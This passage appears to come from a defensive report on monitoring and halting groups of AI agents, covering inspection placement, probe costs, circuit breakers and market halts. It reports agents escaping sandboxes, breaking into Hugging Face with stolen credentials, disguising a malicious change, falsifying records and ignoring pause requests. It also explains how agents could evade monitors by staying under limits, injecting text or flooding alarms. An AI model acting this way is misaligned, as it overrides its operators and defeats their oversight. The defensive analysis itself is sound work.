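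The method maps which outputs depend on which. Each output's weight is the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last inspected, multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. If the agent was last inspected four rounds ago and nine later outputs depend on this one, the weight is 4 × 10 = 40. With a one-round gap and two dependent outputs, the weight is 1 × 3 = 3.

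The method then adds inspection points one at a time, placing each where it most reduces the total weight of unchecked work that later outputs build on. The inspecting model reads everything since the previous inspection point, so it can catch bad outputs produced between points. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the affected work, rolls it back and runs it again.

In one test, groups of agents answered 150 reasoning questions while a fifth of the agents tried to make them fail. Without protection, accuracy fell from 92% to 39%. Inspections restored much of it:

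| Outputs inspected | Accuracy under attack | Text processed per question (tokens) | False alarms without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 6,900 | 0% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 82.0% | 8,010 | – |
| 40%, chosen by the method | 86.0% | 8,180 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 89.3% | 11,310 | 12.0% |

Choosing where to inspect raised scores by four percentage points over inspecting at random, at almost the same cost. The gain was twice as large in a second test, where agents developed research ideas together. Inspecting everything added little or nothing to the scores and more than doubled the false alarms. With more inspections, the system found errors sooner and had less work to redo. On the reasoning questions, raising the inspection rate from 40% to 100% cut the cost of redoing work by about half, but the inspections cost more than that saved.

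The largest groups in these experiments had 16 agents, and the saboteurs didn't try to avoid inspection. An agent that could predict inspections could misbehave where it expected none. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore adds randomness to its choice of what to inspect, arguing that predictable inspections are useless against an agent that exploits them.

Random inspections may also need a minimum number to be effective. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses a game in which agents gain by misreporting and are penalised if an audit catches them. Below a certain number of audits, every agent makes the most profitable false claim, because the risk of getting caught is too small. That minimum grows in proportion to the number of agents. The result applies to agents that weigh penalties against gains, which AI agents may not do. Still, an operator who relies on deterrence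 should increase the number of inspections as the number of agents grows.

An operator with many separate conversations could combine these approaches. If it had time to inspect 200 conversations a day, it could choose 150 that a cheap monitor scores as most suspicious, giving extra weight to those whose results other agents use. It could pick the other 50 at random from conversations that raised no alarm. If the random sample included no harmful conversations after 30 days, or 1,500 inspections, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of unflagged conversations were harmful. A sample of this size would reveal a common problem that the monitor overlooks, but it is far too small to measure misses when one action in 10,000 is harmful, so the operator would still need to plant harmful cases to measure those.

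### What a cheap first stage costs

When one monitor screens everything and a second examines only what the first flags, the computing cost is

cost of first stage + share flagged × cost of second stage.

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computing as the agent and the second uses 50%. If the first stage flags 8.5% of actions, as in auto mode, monitoring uses 1% + 0.085 × 50%, or about 5.3% as much computing as the agent. If it flags 2%, the total is 2%. Reducing false alarms in the first stage therefore saves money as well as time.

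The computing needed for monitoring has fallen quickly because developers now use probes, small classifiers that read the activations a model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that an earlier Anthropic system for blocking dangerous requests needed 23% extra computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Their new system screens everything with a probe and sends what the probe flags to a second stage. The new system needs a fortieth as much computing as an intermediate design in which one language model checked every exchange, and it flags 0.05% of real traffic.

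Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that classifying requests with probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model. In their best combination, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to the language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Alfano and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures, for a probe that adds about 350,000 parameters to a model with 501 billion. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four processors as the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. Sharing processors was better value in this set-up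 unless speed mattered more than cost.

Probes that use little compute can also be accurate. At the same calibrated limit on false alarms, this one caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a general-purpose language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Unlike the language model, the probe had been trained on more than a million labelled examples of cyber misuse. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) went further in saving compute, running 1,000 tiny classifiers at once while keeping 97 to 98% of normal output. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about 80%, so they would suit a first screen better than a final decision.

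These figures don't apply directly to monitoring agents for their own misbehaviour. The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and cyber-misuse probes are designed to detect people misusing a model, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work against a model that deliberately evades it. Companies that can't see a model's activations can use a small language model as the first stage instead of a probe, at a higher cost.

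### Whether monitoring penalises careful operators

A company that monitors its agents has to pay for computing and reviewers, and the monitoring also delays some work and wrongly blocks some. A competitor that skips monitoring avoids these problems. If customers can't tell which company monitors its agents, the one that doesn't can compete by charging less or moving faster. Competition could therefore discourage monitoring even if every company would prefer that they all did it.

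Monitoring now adds little computing cost. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the effect on cost and delay may be small, and Anthropic has since stopped charging most subscribers for the monitoring classifier. Monitoring can save money where it replaces something slower. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive anyway, and the figure doesn't compare auto mode with switching permission checks off, which is how a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start.

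The objection is stronger for staff time and lost progress. In the example of a million actions, reviewing alarms costs about $20,000 a day at $5 each, and better probes won't remove that cost unless they also reduce false alarms. More capable monitors also use more computing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided to use more computing to read its agents' chains of thought, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in 2026 while it built a real-time classifier for them, and a competitor could have kept training during that time. Some of the environments were still paused at the end of August.

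Skipping monitoring also has costs, as Anthropic's search through 481 million old transcripts illustrates. But an operator doesn't bear all the harm from an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on another company. Operators acting in their own interest will therefore monitor less than would be best for everyone, even when monitoring is cheap.

Anthropic says a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but it thinks preventing a race to the bottom across the industry requires coordination with government, and it supports a lawful and verifiable mechanism for this. A shared minimum standard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of careful monitoring, provided it covered results as well as spending. A rule that only required companies to have a monitor would favour those that set the threshold too high for the alarm ever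 to go off. Regulators could instead require each company to report its miss rate on planted cases, the share of actions it monitors and the time from action to alarm.

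## Protecting the monitor from manipulation

A monitor may do much worse in use than in testing, because agents and the people who run them adapt to it, even without intending to. If a company retrains its agents whenever they set off an alarm, the training rewards anything that avoids alarms, including harm that the monitor doesn't recognise. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) cites earlier research in which models learned to obscure their reasoning after training penalised the content of that reasoning.

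### Staying just under a known limit

Suppose a circuit breaker slows any agent that makes more than 100 payments an hour. An agent that makes 99 an hour will never trigger it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone starts aiming at it. The payment count was a useful warning because it usually rose when something went wrong. If agents hold it at 99, operators can no longer use it to tell whether something has gone wrong.

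A cluster of readings just below the limit can be a sign that an agent is trying to avoid triggering the monitor. Very busy hours are normally rarer than fairly busy ones. If the limit is 100 payments an hour, and the log shows 60 hours in which an agent made 80 to 89 payments but 300 in which one made 90 to 99, something is probably holding the count down. The reason may be innocent, since the operator might have told its agents to stay under the limit.

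Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to manipulate the monitor. They propose continually changing what it measures and hiding from agents both the conditions that trigger an intervention and any details of how the monitoring works.

In the payments example, the operator could pick a new limit between 60 and 100 at random every hour. An agent making 80 payments an hour would then have a 50% chance of exceeding the limit in any one hour, and a 97% chance of exceeding it at least once in five. It could reliably avoid alarms only by staying below 60. The limit has to keep changing because agents can learn something about its value from each alarm and share what they learn.

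Some rules don't need to be secret. Anthropic lets users read the default rules for Claude Code's auto mode. Under those rules, the classifier must judge an action by what it would do, however the command is worded. An agent that knows the rules can stay just under a numerical limit more easily than it can get around a ban on sending confidential data to outsiders, although the classifier can still misjudge a case.

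### The objection to secret limits

Secret limits make it harder to hold the people who set them to account, because outsiders can't tell whether a limit is too lax or treats one company's agents more harshly than another's. Secret limits also hurt honest operators. In the example, an agent with 80 legitimate payments to make would face a slowdown half the time, though it would never have broken the fixed limit of 100. Its operator can only be sure of complying by leaving a wide margin, which means losing business.

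Tomašev and colleagues compare their hidden limits to financial audits. A company knows the accounting rules but not which entries the auditor will check. Similarly, an overseer could publish what agents must not do and keep secret only the numerical limits and the timing of the checks. An independent body could record every limit and the reason for it, and publish limits once they are no longer in use. An operator whose agents were stopped could then ask that body to review the decision.

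This answers most of the accountability objection, but some of the unfairness remains. An auditor examines past records, and the company can usually explain an odd entry before facing any consequences. A circuit breaker stops an agent before anyone can explain what it was doing. It therefore makes sense to use hidden limits mainly to decide which agents to inspect, and to publish the limits that automatically stop work. Where a hidden limit has to stop agents, the operator needs a quick way to restart them.

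### Text that influences the monitor

A monitor built on a language model can mistake the material it reviews for instructions. The agent may have written this text, or an outsider may have planted it in a web page or shared database. To check for this, an operator can run the monitor on the same record with and without the suspicious passage. If the passage contains no evidence about the action but the verdict changes, the monitor has responded to something other than evidence.

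An agent's explanation of its own actions can also mislead a monitor, even if it contains no instructions. Howe and Carroll found that a small monitor sometimes recognised a violation from the agent's answer alone, then approved the same answer after reading the agent's reasoning. A larger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. This can happen even when the agent is honest, because its reasoning may accurately record how it came to justify the decision.

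Anthropic shows auto mode's classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's messages or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added the withheld text, the classifier got worse at catching real overreach. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. Showing only the proposed actions produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

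A separate check scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of it. To succeed, an attacker has to get past that check and then make the agent propose an action that passes a classifier whose input excludes the attacker's text.

Delegation between agents can also mislead the monitor. When one agent gives another a task, the instruction appears in the second agent's record where a user's request would normally be, so a task that no person wanted can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. Auto mode also reviews everything the second agent did before its results go back to the first, in case something the second agent read took control of it.

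Evidence suggests that monitors catch more when they can read the agent's reasoning, but Anthropic regards showing the reasoning and withholding it as complementary approaches. A monitor that sees only actions can catch an agent that hides its intentions, while one that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless. An operator who uses both should let the agent's reasoning raise an alarm but never cancel one, so that a persuasive explanation can't make the system more lenient.

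### False and missing records

METR found deliberately falsified records of actions in about 7% (roughly 90 of 1,300) of the transcripts it examined from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In every case, the agents were testing on a small scale whether falsification worked, and the falsified records were easy to spot. METR looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. It acknowledges that a completely successful attempt might not show in a transcript, but it would have expected to see some attempts of middling quality before agents fully succeeded.

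Gaps in the transcripts were more common than falsification. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had restarted, and some seemed to end early. A gap is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

Comparing two records of the same events can reveal both problems. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. A message without a matching action means that part of a transcript is missing or wrong. An operator can also check whether the actions in a transcript had the effects they should have had. If an expected effect is missing, the action may never have happened.

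This works only if agents can't alter both records. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, but by 19 July its agents already had administrator access to a computing cluster that ran the package store where the board was kept. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks the copy is probably accurate but can't rule out changes.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The ledger would still preserve an entry that was false when it was recorded, so entries should come from the service that carries out the action, such as the bank or the code repository, and not from a machine that the agent controls.

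### How reliable METR's AI analysts were

METR's AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it was misleading because the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

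The analysts also made simpler mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR noticed these errors, some only after a while, and expects that others remain.

METR also could not rule out deliberate deception by the AI analysts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so some analysts were reviewing copies of their own model. METR worried that reading about agents cooperating might make the analysts more likely to side with them. It found no specific instance of an analyst lying but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

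Better prompts helped somewhat, but METR still believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Operators in the same position should have people check the original records behind an AI reviewer's most important findings, including some of the cases it dismissed. A second AI reviewer is a poor substitute for these human checks, as the disguised change shows.

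### Whether AI judges favour their relatives

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from models reviewing their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models on code and actions taken through tools. The models judged an action more favourably when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. In another, a model was worse at telling working code from faulty code when it rated its code in the same response that produced it. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

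Simply telling a model that it had written something did not produce this bias, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably reduce it. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. Tests that use stored examples from other models can therefore overstate how well a self-reviewing monitor will perform in use. To remedy the bias, the operator only has to run the monitor in a new conversation.

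A new conversation doesn't help if the monitor is lenient towards related models in general. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested for this leniency with four families of openly available models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family chose the better of two answers from different families in 9,312 comparisons. No judge assessed its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing the support a model family's answers received from the related judge with the support they received from the other three judges. In all four families, the related judge gave more support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Simply checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers is misleading, because it makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Adjusting for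 human ratings of the answers barely changed the effect. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced it by 61%, which suggests that much of the favouritism may be a preference for familiar wording.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear evidence that models prefer their own writing. The data came from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. After adjusting for how appealing each model's text was and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, Żatuchin estimated that judges favoured their own model's text by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a good chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 points or more but could easily have missed a smaller one.

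The models all strongly favored text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

The two results are compatible because Żatuchin's data included only one pair of different models from the same company, too few to test for the favouritism within families that Awuni and colleagues studied. Neither study asked judges to recognise harmful actions. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. In the meantime, an operator can use Awuni and colleagues' method by giving monitors from several families the same planted cases, at the same false-alarm rate. If the monitor from the agent's own family misses noticeably more cases than its general ability would suggest, the operator should choose another monitor.

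### Shared blind spots

Suppose an operator runs two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, both miss 1% of harmful actions (10% × 10%), so 10 out of 1,000 would get past. If they fail on the same actions, 100 would get past, as with one monitor, and the operator would be paying for the second without gaining any protection.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If m is the miss rate of each monitor and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

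m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on one set of exam questions. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two weak monitors with two strong ones should therefore reduce each monitor's misses, but they may share a larger fraction of the misses that remain.

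Combining monitors by majority vote can waste what diversity they have. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Someone answering a legal question can't tell which model to believe, but an operator can look more closely whenever any monitor objects. This causes more false alarms. If two monitors each flag 1% of harmless actions and rarely flag the same ones, together they flag almost 2%.

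Using a different kind of AI judge does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper judges called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and paying for a more advanced version from each company did not remove the overlap.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails at once. An operator with three or more monitors therefore has to count how many planted cases get past all of them.

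Monitors that use different evidence are more likely to fail on different cases. A persuasive explanation can't mislead a program that counts connections between agents, because the program doesn't read explanations. But it will miss harm done by a single agent, which a monitor that reads actions may catch.

### Flooding the monitor with alarms

Agents can also hide a real alarm among many false ones. Suppose six reviewers can handle 72 alarms an hour and agents start setting off 720. If the reviewers choose which to examine at random, they have a 10% chance of examining a given real alarm within the hour. The typical signs are a sudden rise in minor or near-identical alarms from a few agents and a queue that keeps growing. A faulty script can produce the same signs, so the response should not wait until someone has worked out whether the false alarms are deliberate.

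The operator can reserve some reviewers for the most severe alarms, so that minor alarms never take up every reviewer's time. It can also penalize the agent that triggers the alarms. Auto mode ends an agent's run after too many blocked actions if no person is available to investigate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny charge for every interaction between agents, which would be negligible for an agent doing ordinary work but substantial for one sending thousands of messages. They acknowledge that such charges have risks and drawbacks.

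Any limit should apply first to the agents that cause the alarms. If all agents had to stop whenever the alarm queue grew too long, any one of them could halt the others by misbehaving in trivial ways.

### Capture of the monitoring system

Operators can weaken a monitor without switching it off, by raising its threshold, exempting some agents or ignoring certain alarms. Each change may have a good reason at the time. The warning sign is that alarms fall while the monitor misses a larger share of planted test cases.

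Users can bypass a monitor without meaning to, through settings they chose for convenience. Many Claude Code users had approved broad types of command in advance to avoid constant prompts. Anthropic suspends the broadest of these approvals when auto mode starts, because otherwise the classifier would never see the commands that could do the most damage.

Agents may try to take control themselves. Auto mode's default rules block them from disabling logs or changing their own permissions. An attempt to do either deserves attention even if it fails, because few ordinary tasks require it.

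Central enforcement makes capture more damaging because whoever controls the centre controls every safeguard. The independent oversight bodies that Tomašev and colleagues propose could reduce that risk. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose independent evaluators who work inside an AI company and test specific claims about its monitoring, such as that it covers every internal use of agents and would detect a rogue agent. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

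Outside evaluators still depend on the company for access. METR's investigation was unpaid but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and because it disclosed this pressure, readers can judge for themselves. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it again.

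### Building the defences, and what each costs

An operator can build the defences in the order in which information moves through the system, starting with the log.

The services that carry out agents' actions should record those actions directly in a log that the agents cannot write to. This takes engineering work with every service and a lot of storage. The log will also contain passwords, customers' data and other secrets, so it will be a valuable target and need its own protection.

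Limiting what the monitor reads from the agent deprives it of context. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent acts on a job whose number the user never mentioned. Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A monitor that never reads the agent's reasoning also misses useful evidence, although UK AISI reports that the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening anyway.

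A second monitor of different origin needs its own computing power and produces its own false alarms. If it comes from another company, the operator may have to send that company confidential records, possibly including a competitor's secrets. The operator can avoid this by running an openly available model on its own machines, but the best such model may be less capable.

**Planted test cases** show whether the other defences work, provided the cases resemble what agents would actually do. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. Operators should therefore use cases from several sources and replace them regularly. Twenty new cases a week would take about 12 hours of staff time, at half an hour to prepare each one and five minutes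 to review it. Someone also has to make sure a planted case doesn't set off a real emergency response.

Agents should not be able to make or approve changes to the monitor's instructions, threshold or software, or to the list of people who receive its alarms. People therefore have to maintain this part of the system themselves, even if agents could do it faster. If a faulty update makes the monitor block legitimate work at night, the agents will have to wait until someone with the authority to fix it is available.

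## Connecting alarms to automatic halts and to people with authority

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a response in time. An operator has to decide in advance which responses a program may carry out by itself, which need a person, and who that person is. These decisions are hard to make well during an incident, when nobody yet knows whether the alarm is real.

### The ladder of responses

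Responses to an alarm range from writing a log entry to stopping every agent. It usually makes sense to start with the mildest one that could contain the harm, because it does the least damage if the alarm is false.

| Response | What it needs | Can it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Log and alert | A record that agents can't edit, and someone to receive the alert | Yes |
| Slow down | A speed limit outside the agents' control | Yes, if it expires by itself |
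| Raise the cost of acting | Agents with budgets, and a cap on total spending | Yes, within a range set in advance |
| Isolate some agents | An up-to-date list of their links, passwords and sub-agents | Yes, for a short time |
| Halt everything | A safe way to stop each service | Only if the harm would outrun people and stopping is safer than continuing |
| Restart | A known cause, a fix and corrected records | No |

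Slowing agents down mainly gives overseers more time to respond. If 1,200 agents each take one consequential action a minute, they take 18,000 actions in the 15 minutes an overseer spends on an alarm. Slowing them tenfold leaves 1,800 actions to check or undo. Raising the cost of each action has a similar effect on agents that weigh costs, but an attacker who has taken over an agent won't mind spending its owner's money.

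Isolating agents has to block access to shared files as well as direct messages, and it has to include any sub-agents they have started. Freezing an agent and saving its memory is better than deleting it, because investigators will need the evidence.

A halt must not depend on the agents' cooperation. OpenAI says that during the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared to take data, and they did, but another complained that agents had ignored its requests to pause. An operator should therefore stop agents by cutting off their computing power and network access and revoking their passwords, not by sending them an instruction.

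Whether a program should act alone depends on the costs of waiting and of a false alarm. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, an immediate response is worthwhile when

p × harm from waiting > (1 − p) × cost of a needless response.

Suppose 2% of alarms are real, waiting for a person to respond to a real alarm costs $5,000, and needlessly pausing one agent costs $20. The expected cost per alarm is $100 for waiting and about $20 for pausing, so the program should pause the agent at once. If needlessly halting every agent costs $50,000, the expected cost of a full halt is $49,000, which the same alarm doesn't justify.

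### What halts have done in markets

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. The most encouraging example is from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the exchange's software paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds at 14:45:28 New York time because the next trades could have set off a chain of automatic sell orders. According to the report by the US regulators CFTC and SEC, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

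The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. A single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause, but this one suggests that a very short halt can help when the trouble is a temporary shortage of buyers, and that it may not protect connected systems it does not cover. Similarly, stopping one group of AI agents may not protect other groups that share its suppliers or files.

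China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the index reached the second limit within about two minutes of the market reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

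One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how a breaker can make prices more volatile as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan sped up towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a complete stop. US exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and their review concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

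The spacing of the limits may explain some of the difference. The US limits are at falls of 7, 13 and 20%. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to expect a second.

Like a human trader, an AI agent with a deadline could have a reason to rush if it expected a halt, although studies of traders can't show how strong the effect would be in agents. An operator can reduce the incentive by slowing agents gradually as they approach a limit, leaving a wide gap between a slowdown and a full stop, and letting agents keep their place in the queue. To test whether agents rush, the operator could tell some agents in a test environment about the limit and compare them with others that don't know.

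The Bank of England is considering similar tools for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would let firms stop AI-driven activity.

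### Knight Capital's missing halt

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because nothing stopped a faulty program in time. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When trading began, orders meant for the new code activated an old, defective function on that server. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

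Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed those emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

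Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this caused the old function to run there too. They might have avoided this if they had stopped the system before looking for the cause.

A fixed limit that triggered an automatic halt would have stopped Knight's orders long before they threatened the firm, even without a more capable monitor. This is a strong argument for setting hard limits on spending and volume before installing an AI monitor, although such limits work only for harms an operator can count.

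### What a halt can break

A halt can cause harm when people depend on the agents' work. If agents assign ambulances, stopping them without a replacement could delay help. Even in ordinary purchasing, a halt might come after an agent has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the order, and an agent might then pay again after the restart.

Each service therefore needs its own safe state. For purchasing, this could mean finishing payments already under way and starting no new ones. For ambulance dispatch, it could mean switching to a simpler program or to human dispatchers, who need regular practice to take over. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), similarly proposes completing unfinished work, reconciling the outcomes, and testing recovery.

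Backlogs make restarting harder. Suppose agents normally use 80% of a system's capacity. A one-hour halt leaves a backlog that would take 48 minutes to clear at full capacity, but new work leaves only 20% of capacity free, so catching up takes four hours. During that time, traffic runs above its usual level and may set off the circuit breaker again. Restarting a few agents first and adding the rest in stages makes this less likely and limits the damage if the original fault remains.

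Someone could also provoke a false alarm to shut down a service. A competitor might send a company's agents messages written to look like a malicious prompt spreading from agent to agent. The operator can make this harder by requiring two kinds of evidence before halting everything, such as an alarm from a monitor that reads messages and an abnormal number of payments.

Suppose two monitors err independently and each raises a false alarm on 1% of days. If either alarm can halt the system, the system will stop needlessly about seven times a year. If a halt requires both alarms, that will happen about once in 27 years. But if each monitor catches 90% of real emergencies, requiring both alarms lowers the catch rate to 81%. A sensible compromise is to let either monitor slow the agents or isolate a few of them, and to require both for an automatic halt of the whole population. An attacker who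 can fool both monitors could still trigger a needless halt, so every automatic halt needs a person who can quickly review it.

### Slowing, separating or restricting agents instead

The main alternative to monitoring agents at full speed is to limit them so that people can keep up. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon, argues for putting an agent in a "box", an exact set of rules outside the agent that determines which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Brooker argues that careful prompting helps agents succeed at their tasks but can't guarantee safety, because the flexibility that makes agents useful also makes them hard to predict.

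Tomašev and colleagues propose separating their market for agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways. The plan relies heavily on automated monitoring inside the market, but people would check outputs such as payments and messages before they affected real systems.

Speed limits also reduce how much harm can happen before a halt. The largest possible loss is

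actions per minute × largest loss per action × minutes to stop.

Suppose 50 purchasing agents can each make two payments a minute of up to $1,000. If stopping them takes 30 minutes, they could lose $3 million. To keep the loss below about $100,000, the operator could stop them within a minute, which requires automation, or limit the whole group to three payments a minute, which gives people the full half hour to stop them. These figures assume that the operator notices the problem at once, so any delay in detection adds to the stopping time.

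Delaying actions matters most when they are currently too fast to catch. According to a Mondaq summary of research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, agents can make thousands of transactions in seconds, so harm can outpace a firm's oversight. Holding payments for an hour removes much of that danger. It also weakens Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion that monitoring can't reduce irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that a review can't intercept an irreversible action, but a review can intercept one that is still waiting in a queue.

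The same economists give another reason to prefer restrictions. A monitor has to improve whenever the agent does, while permanently removing a dangerous power from the agent keeps working however capable it becomes. For example, nobody can persuade an agent to send money if it has no way to do so.

However, restrictions can have drawbacks. If 20 reviewers had to approve every consequential action of 1,200 agents, and each approval took a minute, each agent could take only one such action an hour instead of its usual one a minute. Separated agents can't share useful discoveries, and exact rules block legitimate actions that nobody anticipated. Each exception takes staff time, and a growing list of exceptions can eventually make the rule ineffective.

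Fixed rules can also have gaps. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes meant to contain its agents, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package store. A purely rule-based system would have had no separate way to detect the escape. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of evaluation. Such precautions are well worth having, but they don't make harmful behaviour impossible.

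Restrictions are the better choice when an operator can state exactly what an agent needs to do, the harm would be irreversible, and a delay would do little harm. Paying a fixed list of suppliers is one example. Restrictions are also better when the monitor lacks access to the evidence it needs. They are less suitable for open-ended research, where useful and harmful actions can be hard to separate in advance, or for defending against a fast cyberattack. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury advised firms to consider automated defences that can act about as fast as AI-driven attacks.

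Most operators will need both hard limits, which can cap the worst losses, and a monitor, which can look for harm within those limits. The monitor can be less capable if the limits are tighter.

### Who may stop and who may restart

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI connected its chain-of-thought monitors to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. Paging both groups makes it more likely that someone will recognise the problem, whether it is in the agents' behaviour or in the software. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

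When people are unsure whether there is a problem, this rule requires agents to stop, whereas they would otherwise tend to keep running until someone proved there was one. If responders on 19 July had treated the alert as severe and had not ruled out danger, the rule would have required a pause about five hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

The rule has weaknesses. Thirty minutes is two-thirds of the time Knight Capital's disaster lasted. Responders who want to avoid an expensive pause might also dismiss an alert too quickly, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they advised letting the agents continue. An operator can guard against this by requiring a written reason for every dismissal and having a second person review a sample. OpenAI's description also covers what responders should do once paged, but not what happens if nobody answers.

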